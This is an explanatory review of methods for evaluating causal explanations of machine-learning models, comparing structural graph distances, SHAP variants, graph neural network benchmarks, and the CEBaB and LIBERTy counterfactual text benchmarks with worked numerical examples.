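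Leaving variables out of the score can also change the result. Ng and colleagues generated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, so coffee corresponds to Z. For one case, Kernel SHAP, a standard method, gave coffee a value of 1.95, while their causal version of SHAP gave it 0. They used SHAP values from a model without the coffee input as the reference. Their published error scores leave coffee out, and for five of the six methods they match the sum of squared errors for smoking and stress. Independent SHAP came second by that measure, with an error of 1.64, although it gave coffee 1.82. Adding the squared error for coffee, with 0 as the correct value, raises its total to 4.93 and moves it behind Asymmetric Shapley Values, at 3.29, while the causal version stays first.

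In Ng and colleagues' second artificial dataset, body-mass index was the only direct cause of heart risk, and diet and sleep acted through it. They left body-mass index out of the reference because its links to diet and sleep made a correct value hard to interpret. A benchmark can include such a variable if its designers specify in advance whether explanations should report direct effects, total effects or some other division of credit.

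### Counting wrong arrows

An explanation may also describe how the causes are connected, for example by stating that dehydration damaged the kidneys and that the damage raised the risk. The evaluator can draw these claims as a graph and compare it with the reference. The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance, or SHD:

SHD = arrows missing + arrows added + arrows reversed

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, define the distance as the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs. A reversed arrow therefore counts once, and a distance of 0 means that the graphs are identical.

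The explanation about the kidneys contains X → M and M → Y. Both are true, but it lacks X → Y and X → Z, so its distance is 2. Explanation A from earlier amounts to three arrows into the risk score, Y. One of them (Z → Y) is false, and A also lacks X → M and X → Z, so its distance is 3. But A is a feature attribution, which cannot express arrows between inputs. If the evaluator compares only the arrows into Y, A's distance is 1.

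Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, warn that the distance can mislead when the true graph has few arrows. For example, the risk score has two real causes. If we count only the arrows into Y, an explanation that lists no causes has a distance of 2, while one that lists both real causes and three false ones has a distance of 3, so the blank explanation gets the better score. Reporting precision and recall as well reveals the problem, because the blank explanation has a recall of 0.

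The distance also gives every wrong arrow the same weight. Peters and Bühlmann compare two incorrect versions of a five-variable graph, one with an extra arrow and one with a reversed arrow. Both have an SHD of 1, but someone using them to predict the effects of interventions would make no errors with the first and eight with the second. Their alternative, the structural intervention distance, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the graph would give a wrong answer about how intervening on the first variable affects the second.

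The dehydration graph has 12 such pairs, and reversing X → M gives the wrong answer for five of them. An analyst who believed that kidney damage caused dehydration would adjust for kidney damage when estimating the effect of dehydration on risk, and would get 0.5 instead of 3.5. Adding the false arrow Z → Y gives no wrong answers, because an analyst with enough data would find that its effect was zero. This leniency makes sense for a graph used to calculate effects, but it is a serious defect in a score for explanations, because the evaluator wants to catch mistakes like naming dry mouth as a cause of risk.

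### Deriving the explanation from the causal model

An evaluator can also generate a complete reference explanation from a causal model. In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) proposed an early method for this, called Structural Causal Explanations. Their example is an elderly patient, Hans, whose mobility score is 26.2, compared with an average of 35.6. In the causal model, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility.

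To explain why Hans's mobility is poor, the algorithm starts at mobility and works backwards. For each parent, it checks:

- whether the parent's value, above or below average, would push the result in the direction observed, given the sign of the arrow;
- whether it would instead have pushed the other way;
- which parent has the largest effect, if there is more than one.

It then does the same for the parents' parents, and stops when it reaches variables without parents. For Hans, the explanation is that his mobility is poor because his health is poor, which is mostly due to his age, despite his good diet. This explanation gives the causes in order, with their directions and some indication of their strength.

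Zečević and colleagues gave the same causal model to CXPlain, an existing method that estimates how much a model's error grows when it loses an input. CXPlain rated all three factors as relevant, with age first, food habits second and health last. It correctly placed age above food habits, but it did not mark effects as positive or negative, so a reader could not tell that Hans's diet had helped him. The researchers concluded that an explanation method may fail to give causal explanations even when the true causal model is available.

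The missing signs are a shortcoming, but CXPlain's ranking is harder to judge. The ranking is wrong about direct effects, because it puts health last and health is the only direct cause of mobility. It could still be right about total effects, since age and food habits act through health, and an indirect cause can have a larger effect per point than the variable it acts through, as dehydration does in the earlier example.

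The same study shows that SHD misses sign errors. An algorithm that learned the causal graph from data added an arrow from age to mobility and gave the arrow from food habits to health the wrong sign. The resulting explanation attributed Hans's poor health mostly to his good diet. SHD counts only the extra arrow, although the wrong sign did more to make the explanation absurd.

### What a graph without numbers can score

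Experts may supply arrows without any effect sizes. Zečević and colleagues note that their algorithm then treats all effects as equal and cannot identify the strongest cause. The scores available to an evaluator depend on what the graph contains:

| Reference contains | Scores it supports |
|---|---|
| Arrows | Precision, recall, structural Hamming distance |
| Arrows and signs | The above, and sign agreement |
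| Arrows, signs and effect sizes | The above, and rank agreement, rank correlation and error in effect size |

Arrows alone are still enough to catch some serious errors. If no route that follows the arrows leads from a variable to the outcome, the variable's effect is exactly zero. An evaluator can then measure, for example, the share of an attribution that goes to variables with no effect. In the lung cancer example, Kernel SHAP gave coffee about 35% of the total.

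The arrows in a causal graph don't show which of two real causes matters more, and the cause nearer the outcome is not always stronger. Kidney damage is nearer to the risk score than dehydration is, but its total effect per point is less than half that of dehydration. Even signed arrows may not show whether a cause raises or lowers the outcome overall when it acts by several routes. If dehydration raised the risk through the kidneys and lowered it directly, the sign of its total effect would depend on which effect was larger.

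One way to fill in the missing numbers is to estimate them from data, as Ng and colleagues did by regression. The reference answer then depends on both the data and the graph, and a common cause missing from the graph can distort that answer. Toker and colleagues instead compute effects from generated counterfactual texts.

### DAG-faithfulness

All of these scores use a graph of the world as the reference, not a graph of the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) therefore proposes scoring explanations against the graph that the model has learned. The proposal is for models that forecast time series, such as a patient's heart rate over the next few hours.

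In the model's graph, every past reading and every forecast is a separate variable. An arrow runs from a reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that reading after accounting for all the other readings and forecasts. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its own graph is Markov-equivalent to the model's, which means that the two graphs imply exactly the same conditional independences. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, the formal name for a graph without loops.)

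The evaluator does not have to work out the model's whole graph first. Each possible arrow can have its own test, which uses queries to the model and held-out data to check whether the forecast is independent of one reading given all the rest. The paper outlines a protocol that varies with how much the evaluator knows:

- If the data are artificial and the model is simple enough to read, the evaluator computes the SHD between the explanation's graph and the model's.
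- If the data are artificial but the model is not readable, the graph that generated the data stands in for the model's graph. The score then mixes errors in the explanation with errors in what the model learned.
- If the data are real and nobody knows either graph, the evaluator changes a reading that the explanation leaves unconnected and keeps the other readings fixed. The forecast should not change.

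The same tests apply to feature attributions once the evaluator chooses a cutoff for turning their numbers into arrows. *XAI-Units* (2025) supports the preference for readable models, because it argues that reference answers from artificial data are trustworthy only when the evaluator pairs them with handcrafted models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues knew of no framework with artificial reference answers for time series, so a working benchmark of this kind would fill a gap.

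So far the protocol is only a proposal. The paper reports no SHD scores and no results from the independence test, and it leaves open how to build a method that is DAG-faithful in general. Its experiments apply the criterion by hand to three tiny models with two readings each:

- The first model uses only the second reading, so the correct score for the first reading is 0.
- The second model uses both, so the first reading should get a score above 0.
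- The third model includes the difference between the second reading and a fixed multiple of the first. In the data, this difference is always 0, so the paper again treats 0 as the correct score for the first reading.

Ten of the 11 explanation methods failed on at least one model. The exception, Dynamask, passed because it gave the first reading a score of 0.01 in the second model. TS-MULE gave the first reading a score of 0.01 in the first model, and the paper counted this as an error. A cutoff of 0.02 would have reversed both verdicts.

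One of the paper's theoretical claims also conflicts with its results. The paper argues that both marginal and conditional SHAP must give the first reading some credit in a model like the first one, because the two readings are correlated. But Kernel SHAP gave that reading 0.00. *Causal Shapley Values* would predict this result for marginal SHAP, which represents only direct effects.

In the third model, changing the first reading while keeping the second fixed changes the forecast, because the first reading is in the formula. The protocol's check for real data would therefore reject an explanation that leaves out the arrow from the first reading to the forecast, even though the paper treats the omission as correct. The independence test also has trouble, because each reading exactly determines the other. Neither adds information once the other is known, so the test would find no arrow from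 either. Removal-based metrics have the same trouble with redundant inputs.

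## If an explanation contradicts the experts, which of them is wrong?

An expert graph shows what causes an outcome in the world, while an explanation should state what caused a model's output. These can differ because a model learns to predict from any inputs that carry information about the outcome, whether or not they cause it. So an explanation may score badly against the experts' graph because it correctly describes a model that the experts would object to. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that, for models that take networks as input, it is a mistake to compare a model's explanations with a reference answer if the model does not rely on what that answer lists.

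### A near copy of a cause

The dehydration example from the previous section shows the problem after a few changes. Dehydration (X) and kidney damage (M) now vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dryness of the mouth (Z) is almost a copy of dehydration:

- risk = 2 × X + M + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1
- Z = X + error, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.1

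One model uses dehydration and kidney damage to explain 83.3% of the variation in risk between patients. Another doesn't use dehydration but computes 1.98 × Z + M, which explains 82.7%, a difference few hospitals would notice.

For a patient who scores 1 on all three inputs, the model that uses dryness outputs 2.98. A faithful explanation attributes 1.98 to dryness, 1 to kidney damage and 0 to dehydration. The experts' graph has no arrow from dryness to risk, so this explanation has a precision and recall of 0.5. A false explanation that attributes the 1.98 to dehydration instead has a precision and recall of 1.

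If nurses moistened every patient's mouth, so that dryness was 0 for everyone, the model that uses dryness would explain only 17% of the variation, while the other model would be unaffected. The hospital could have anticipated this problem from the faithful explanation, but would have expected no problem if it had relied on the false one.

Two models and two explanations make four cases:

| Inputs the model uses | Inputs the explanation credits | Faithful? | Precision and recall |
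|---|---|---|---|
| X and M | X and M | Yes | 1 |
| X and M | Z and M | No | 0.5 |
| Z and M | Z and M | Yes | 0.5 |
| Z and M | X and M | No | 1 |

The faithful explanation scores higher than the unfaithful one when the model follows the experts' graph, but lower when the model departs from it. The calculation doesn't use the model, so the score can't show which is the case.

How much we learn from a high score therefore depends on how often models follow the graph. Suppose that a method's explanations are faithful 80% of the time, whichever model it explains, and that only these four cases can arise. If 90% of models follow the graph, an explanation with a high score has a 97% chance of being faithful. If half of them do, the chance is 80%, the same as before scoring. If only 20% do, the chance falls to 50%, so a high score is evidence against the explanation. Real explanations can also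 name inputs that the model doesn't use and the experts consider irrelevant, and the score does detect those errors.

### Networks that solve the task another way

Research on graph neural networks provides real examples. To test explanation methods, researchers often plant a pattern in a random graph, such as five nodes joined in the shape of a house, and train a network to detect it. The pattern then serves as the reference answer. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that many such comparisons are unfair to the explanation methods. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they identified:

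- The network may predict one class by default. If it answers "cycle" whenever it finds no house, the cycle played no part in the answer.
- Part of the pattern may be enough for a correct prediction, in which case the network can ignore the rest.
- A trivial method, such as listing a node's nearest neighbours, may match the reference answer without any connection to the network's reasoning.
- The network may have learned the task badly, so an explanation that misses the pattern may be accurate.
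- The network's design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the pattern.

*DT+GNN* (Müller et al., 2022) reports some of these problems in networks with perfect test accuracy. The paper describes a graph network whose steps can be converted into readable decision trees. In one task, the network had to decide whether a graph contained a house or a five-node cycle. It learned to recognise only houses and called everything else a cycle. Under the benchmark, an explanation of a "cycle" prediction is still supposed to highlight the cycle.

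In another task, the network had to pick out the nodes of six-node cycles attached to a binary tree. Almost every node in the tree has one or three connections, while most nodes in a cycle have two. The network therefore selected nodes whose neighbours had two connections. It made its prediction before any node had received information from the whole cycle, so an explanation that highlighted all six nodes would match the benchmark but misdescribe the network.

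*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found similar redundancy in the house pattern, where the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. It proposes searching for the smallest sufficient pattern for each trained network and using that as the reference answer. This answer describes the network, but the search is in effect another explanation method that also needs to be checked.

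Faber and colleagues instead designed tasks that a good network can solve in fewer ways. The three tests in their code are infection, community and saturation. In the infection test, some nodes of a directed graph are infected, and the network predicts the length of the shortest path from an infected node to each other node. It needs the whole path to work out the length. A related test of negative evidence has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 white ones, and the network decides whether a white node has more red or blue neighbours. If the answer is red, the blue neighbours are evidence against it, and the other white nodes are irrelevant.

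No explanation method did well on all three tests. Two methods designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did poorly. Simpler methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a tiny change in an input, had mixed results. Because the networks had few other ways to solve the tasks, these failures are better evidence against the explanation methods than low scores on the older benchmarks.

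Later theory supports that reading for one of the failures, GNNExplainer's inability to distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. GNNExplainer gives every connection a weight between 0 and 1. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the conditions studied, the method pushes the weight to 1 if the connection consistently raises the score for the predicted class and to 0 if it consistently lowers it. Irrelevant connections also tend towards 0, because the method penalises large explanations. This failure therefore comes from GNNExplainer, regardless of what the network learned.

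Researchers rarely have such control over medical records. The records contain many near-duplicate inputs, such as two laboratory tests for the same organ, and nobody can redesign a disease so that only one set of inputs predicts it. Toker and colleagues avoid the objection by taking their reference answer from the model's own outputs on counterfactual texts.

### True to the model or true to the data

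Researchers who design feature attributions have a related dispute about what attributions should describe. Some want them to be true to the model, so an input that the model doesn't use should get no credit. Others want them to be true to the data, so an input should get credit for the information it carries about the output, even if the model gets that information from another input.

SHAP has a version for each side, and the two differ in how they treat missing inputs. The marginal version fills in each missing input without regard to the known ones. The conditional version infers it from them. For the patient who scores 1 on everything, the credit for dehydration and dryness is as follows, and kidney damage gets 1 throughout:

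| Version of SHAP | Model that uses dehydration | Model that uses dryness |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | dehydration 2, dryness 0 | dehydration 0, dryness 1.98 |
| Conditional | dehydration 1.01, dryness 0.99 | dehydration 0.99, dryness 0.99 |

In both models, the conditional version divides the credit almost equally between dehydration and dryness, because each adds little once the other is known.

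The argument for the marginal version is that it shows which inputs the hospital's model uses. An auditor needs this to find out whether the model depends on dryness or on a patient's race, while the conditional version can give credit to an input that isn't in the model's formula.

The argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one relies on impossible patients, such as one with a very dry mouth but no dehydration. Such records are out-of-distribution, as records with deleted inputs can be. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, makes the same criticism of LIME, a popular method that changes inputs independently and fits a simple formula to the results. On this view, LIME's numbers may reflect the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic records. The conditional version also gives a biologist studying the disease nearly the same result from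 two equally good models.

An expert graph gives dryness no credit, while the conditional version of SHAP gives it about half, even for the model that uses only dehydration and kidney damage. Data can show that dehydration and dryness go together, but the experts supply the claim that moistening the mouth would not lower the risk. An evaluator who scores attributions against their graph is asking for explanations that are true to the world, which neither version of SHAP is designed to provide.

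### Which system is the relevant one?

Karimi argues, against the common view, that explanations do have a ground truth, which is the causal model "that governs the relevant system." The paper sorts people's questions into six types, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. One theorem holds that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six, and another that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong. Since the true causal model is rarely available, Karimi recommends approximate ones that incorporate known relationships from the field, which would give experts a clear role.

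However, "the relevant system" could mean at least three things for the model that uses dryness. The table shows how much one more point of each variable adds:

| System | Dehydration | Dryness | Kidney damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient: effect on actual risk | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI model: effect of editing the record on the output | 0 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Both together: effect of changing the patient on the output | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1 |

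In the combined system, dehydration dries the mouth and the dry mouth raises the output, so dehydration is a real cause of the output even though the model never uses it. An explanation that credits dehydration with 1.98 is wrong about which inputs the model used, but right about what would happen to the output if the patient became more dehydrated. Michiels and colleagues' reference answer from the previous section is the second kind of claim, since it measures an input's total effect on the model's output.

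Karimi uses the world's causal model to answer questions about bias in the world, and the AI model's own causal model to answer questions about its internal architecture. But the sufficiency theorem uses only a causal model of the process that generated the data. If that process includes only the patients, the theorem fails in the near-copy example. A complete causal model of dehydration, dryness, kidney damage and risk is compatible with both AI models, so we can't tell from it which one the hospital is using.

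The proof avoids this problem by including the AI model's inputs, hidden layers and outputs among the variables, so it concerns the combined system. Clinicians can supply the causal knowledge about patients, but the rest has to come from studying the AI model. Karimi describes the study of models' internal mechanisms as a successful case of this kind of causal discovery, though a model's billions of components are too many for a person to follow.

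The other theorem is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that any two different causal models differ on at least one of the six questions, which is close to its conclusion. Karimi presents both theorems as an ideal to approximate and accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* argues that people and technologies construct reference data, and that researchers should discuss the choices involved. This conflicts with Karimi less than the titles suggest, because each row of the table has a definite correct answer, but the evaluator must choose which row to use. A physician deciding whether to give fluids needs the patient's row, while an engineer deciding whether to trust the alarm needs one of the others.

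### Does high accuracy show that the model agrees with the experts?

One defence of expert graphs is that an accurate model must have learned the real causes. DFKI's catalogue calls this the central assumption behind comparing explanations with reference answers. It also repeats a recommendation to score only cases where the model's prediction is correct and sufficiently confident.

That precaution removes cases where the model's prediction was wrong, but it doesn't help with near copies, because the two models in the example would usually be right about the same patients. Müller and colleagues' networks had perfect accuracy, so a filter for correct predictions would have removed nothing.

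Müller and colleagues' most relevant result for expert knowledge concerns MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Several papers on explanation methods had treated a nitro group, one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, as the correct explanation. But every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence cannot separate the two classes. Their network instead counted atoms with three neighbours that each had at least two connections of their own. It predicted that a molecule was mutagenic if it found four or more such atoms, and this rule was 89% accurate. An explanation that names nitro groups would therefore be wrong about this network, even though the chemists may be right about nitro groups.

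These results show that such shortcuts work, but they come from an unusual network built to be readable, so they don't establish that ordinary networks take them. There is also evidence that the problem can be mild. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on reference answers with scores for whether the named parts were necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction, and found that the two correlated strongly on three datasets. One of these was the cycle task, where part of the pattern is enough. An explanation that finds half a cycle still overlaps with the reference answer, so it scores higher than one that finds none of it. The ranking of methods can therefore stay the same even if the reference answer is too long.

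Accuracy does narrow the possibilities. A model that used only kidney damage would explain 17% of the variation in risk, so a model that explains 83% must also use information about dehydration, which it could get from dehydration itself or from dryness. The defence therefore works best in fields where no other input is a close substitute for a cause. On benchmarks built on experts' own criteria, expert alignment is only weakly linked to accuracy.

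### Can one score judge the model and the explanation together?

Another defence is that the score need not judge the explanation alone. A low score means that the model, the explanation or both contradict the experts, and a hospital would want to know in any case. This is a sound reason to investigate low scores. An engineer can then change dryness in the record while holding dehydration fixed, and rerun the model.

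High scores are hard to interpret because two errors can cancel out. If a model relies on dryness but its explanation attributes the prediction to dehydration, both the model and the explanation are wrong, yet the combined score is perfect. A hospital that investigates only low scores will miss this case.

The combined score also gives developers of explanation methods a bad incentive. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, created a dataset called MixMotif to train a deliberately biased network and test whether explanation methods revealed the bias, as they reasoned a successful explanation should. Scoring explanations by their agreement with the intended causes would penalise methods that revealed the bias, so a developer who tuned a method to raise its score would be training it to hide biases.

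The score is much more informative when the evaluator already knows that the explanations are faithful. In the near-copy example, anyone can read the true contributions from the two formulas, so a low score means that the model itself departs from the experts' graph, not that the explanation misrepresents the model.

### Do users need a true account of the model at all?

A physician may care less about the model's computation than about getting a reason that can be checked at the bedside. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". "The patient is dehydrated" is useful for that purpose because the physician can check for dehydration and treat it, while "the patient's mouth is dry" describes a symptom.

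This is a good argument for giving physicians expert knowledge, but a textbook or checklist could supply the same sentence without an AI model. Presenting that sentence as the model's reason adds a claim about how the model will behave. Suppose a nurse moistens the patient's mouth and dryness falls from 1 to 0. The model's output drops from 2.98 to 1, although the patient is just as dehydrated as before. A physician who believes the model responded to dehydration will think the patient has improved.

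Whether explanations help users is also an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit-card fraud detection with the same group of experts. One found better results when the model provided explanations, and the other, with a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference. In a third study, five anaesthetists made better predictions when they had both a model's suggestions and its explanations, but they were never tested with the suggestions alone, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. Chaszczewicz concludes that explanations should not be used to justify decisions without solid evidence that they improve how people work with AI. An expert-alignment score cannot provide that evidence, because it measures agreement with experts rather than whether people make better decisions.

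## What do benchmarks find when the causal structure is built into the data?

Researchers who build their own data can take both the world's causal structure and the model's behavior into account when they judge an explanation. If they know how each case came about, they can use the causal graph to work out what it would have looked like with one variable changed. They can then run the model on both versions, measure the effect as the change in output, and compare the explanation with it.

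### Restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind for text. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) at a time and keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example from the paper, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter gets four stars. When it is edited to call the lobster terrible, it gets two. The dataset has 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits most labellers agreed that the concept had changed as intended.

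The reference effect is f(x′) − f(x), the model's output on the counterfactual text minus its output on the original. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without access to x′.

The crowdworkers also rated the reviews, so each change's effect on people's ratings can be compared with its effect on the model's predictions. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the predictions of BERT, an early language model trained on the reviews, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. CEBaB would score an explanation that gave service an effect of 1.42 as correct, because it matches the effect on BERT's predictions, even though it overstates the effect on people's ratings.

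Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods, and most did worse than a simple baseline that finds a different review with the desired combination of concepts and uses the model's output on that review. Gat, Calderon and colleagues later got better results by asking a large language model to rewrite the original review (*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, 2023).

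Toker and colleagues suspect that this success is weak evidence about causes. Crowdworkers and language models both make small edits to a short text, so methods may score well on a benchmark with human-written counterfactuals mainly because they edit as people do. Those counterfactuals are themselves guesses, since nobody knows what the diner would really have written after a worse meal.

### Counterfactuals from a known process

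In LIBERTy, their benchmark, Toker and colleagues therefore wrote the causal process themselves. It has three datasets:

- interviews between a nurse and a human resources officer, from which a model predicts whether the nurse experiences violence at work;
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza;
- job applicants' personal statements, from which it predicts how strong the applicant is.

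Each dataset has a structural causal model with seven or eight concepts and the outcome. In the interviews, for example, one equation sets the nurse's department:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

The result is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then writes the interview from the full list of values. It runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most likely next word fragment, and the same instructions should give the same text. At a higher temperature, the original and the counterfactual would also differ by chance. Texts written at temperature zero tend to be generic, so GPT-4o also receives a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template for the structure.

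One published example is James, a male African American nurse in psychiatry. The coding gives men a 1 for gender and African Americans a 0 for race. If his noise term was 0.8, the equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2. To produce the interview he would have given as a woman, the researchers follow Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: recover the noise, the persona and the template. Because the researchers generated the data, they can simply look these up.
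2. Action: set gender to female.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream, and have GPT-4o write the new interview. The department equation now gives 1.2, so the nurse works in intensive care.

The counterfactual interview has both changes, and the difference in the explained model's output between the two interviews is the reference effect of gender.

This effect is exact for the process that the researchers defined, but that process includes incidental details that GPT-4o introduces when it writes the texts. James says he first trained as a registered nurse and then found his calling as a licensed practical nurse, a more junior grade. The counterfactual nurse has no name and chose the junior licence to start work quickly. Neither change follows from gender or department. If the explained model reacts to such details, its reaction becomes part of the reference effect, and no explanation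 method could be expected to predict it. Human annotators still found the pairs convincing. On average, they gave a score of 4.44 out of 5 for how likely it was that the same person wrote both texts in parallel worlds that differed only in the listed concepts.

### Distance and order

The explained models output a probability for each class, so an effect is a list of changes in those probabilities. Suppose an applicant's chances of being rated weak, qualified and outstanding are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a higher degree changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The effect of the degree is then (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). LIBERTy scores an explanation's estimate of such effects in two ways.

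Error distance is the average gap between the estimate and the reference:

error distance = average of dist(reference effect, estimated effect)

Here dist is the mean of three measures: the angle between the two lists (as cosine distance), the straight-line distance between them, and the difference in their lengths as vectors. If an explanation doubles every correct number, the cosine distance is 0 and the other two measures are each 0.37, so the error distance is 0.25.

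Order-faithfulness ignores size. Gat and colleagues proposed the underlying condition, which is that an explanation should rank one change above another only if its true effect is larger, and vice versa. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score for each pair of changes:

order-faithfulness = share of classes where (reference₁ − reference₂) and (estimate₁ − estimate₂) have the same sign

Suppose losing a record of volunteering has an effect of (0.1, 0, −0.1). Subtracting this from the effect of the degree gives (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). If an explanation doubles both effects, the difference becomes (−0.8, 0.2, 0.6). The signs are the same, so the explanation's order-faithfulness is 1. The score therefore suits methods whose numbers are on an arbitrary scale. Random guesses would get about half the signs right.

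### Matching beats rewriting

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained three of the models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts and used the other two, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, without further training.

Five of the methods rely on matching. To estimate the effect of making a nurse female, a matching method searches a pool of 500 texts for the most similar ones with a female nurse, and compares the model's outputs on those with its output on the original. The methods differ in how they measure similarity. These are the averages for explanations of single cases:

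| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model fine-tuned on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on probabilities for every concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, using a model without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
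| Counterfactuals generated by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (forum posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranks concepts for a whole dataset. It ordered 41% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 85% for fine-tuned matching.

Generated counterfactuals, the best method on CEBaB, are close to the bottom on LIBERTy, and their order-faithfulness is no better than guessing. Gat and colleagues had proved that methods which approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximate texts produce the same average output as the true counterfactuals. These results suggest that the generated texts don't meet that condition.

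Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to edits that follow a language model's assumptions instead of the actual process. The edits were written by Gemini-1.5-Pro, whose prompt specified which concepts were downstream of the change, but the model had to infer how they would respond. Shared style may also explain the success of matching. The matched texts come from the same pool of GPT-4o writing as the reference texts, while the edits are in another model's style. Since GPT-4o rewrites incidental details in the reference texts, a careful edit that leaves those details alone may lose points.

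Results also vary a lot around these averages. Fine-tuned matching measures similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error is 0.16 when the explained model is also a DeBERTa fine-tuned for the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next-best method's error is 0.52. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error, at 0.43, although fine-tuned matching had slightly better order-faithfulness. Generated counterfactuals did worst on the forum posts, particularly with Llama, where their order-faithfulness was 0.10. That is far below the score expected from guessing, probably because many edits left Llama's output unchanged, and a difference of zero is neither positive nor negative.

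The choice of prompt may also have slightly worsened the results for the generated counterfactuals. The prompt used had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54, against 0.54 and 0.58 for one that listed all the concepts without identifying which were downstream. The paper nevertheless describes the prompt it used as the best of four. The gap is too small to change the overall ranking.

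### What a wrong arrow would do

Every arrow in LIBERTy's causal graph is correct because the texts were generated from that graph. Applying the method to real patient notes would require experts to supply the graph, and they might make mistakes.

LIBERTy's graph for the forum posts has an arrow from light sensitivity to headache. A neurologist might object that migraine causes both and that neither causes the other. Take a migraine patient with strong light sensitivity and a strong headache, each scored 2. With a noise term of 0.3 and no nasal congestion, the benchmark's equation sets headache to 1 if light sensitivity falls to 0. Now suppose that a model's probability of migraine rises by 0.2 for each point of light sensitivity and by 0.3 for each point of headache. Removing each symptom has these effects on the output:

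| Graph | Removing light sensitivity | Removing headache |
|---|---|---|
| Light sensitivity → headache | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| No arrow between them | −0.4 | −0.6 |

With an arrow from light sensitivity to headache, removing light sensitivity also makes the headache milder, so light sensitivity has the larger effect. Without the arrow, headache has the larger effect. The model is the same in both cases, but an explanation that ranks headache first is correct only when judged against the reference without the arrow.

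A wrong arrow can even make a concept that the model ignores appear to affect its output. If the model used only headache, removing light sensitivity would still have an effect of −0.3 under the first graph. That is the correct effect of changing the patient only if light sensitivity does cause headaches.

The mistake is still less harmful than it would be if the expert graph were the reference answer. If a model relied on dry mouth, a faithful explanation of it would score badly against the expert graph, whereas a LIBERTy-style reference would give dryness its full 1.98. Errors in the arrows matter only for effects that pass through other concepts. An evaluator who measures direct effects by holding every other concept fixed, as Matton and colleagues do, needs experts only to list the concepts.

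Toker and colleagues adapted and simplified the graph for the interviews from the Minnesota Nurses' Study, a 2004 survey of violence against nurses. For the forum posts they used published links between symptoms and diseases, and for the job applications, patterns in US labour statistics. They do not claim that the graphs match the real world, and the equations certainly don't. Race, for instance, is a number from 0 to 3, and each step adds 0.4 to an applicant's education score before rounding. They argue that this doesn't matter, because faithfulness concerns the model being explained. That is true when comparing explanation methods within the benchmark, but it also means that LIBERTy hasn't tested how well the method works with a graph from experts.

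### Do models learn the causes in their data?

Because the true equations are known, LIBERTy can also show whether a model trained on the data responds to each concept as strongly as the outcome itself does. The sensitivity score adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities when a concept changes. These are some of the results for violence against nurses:

| | Gender | Department | Age | Race |
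|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5 (trained on the data) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa (trained on the data) | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| T5 (trained on the data) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o (not trained on it) | 0.59 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 (not trained on it) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

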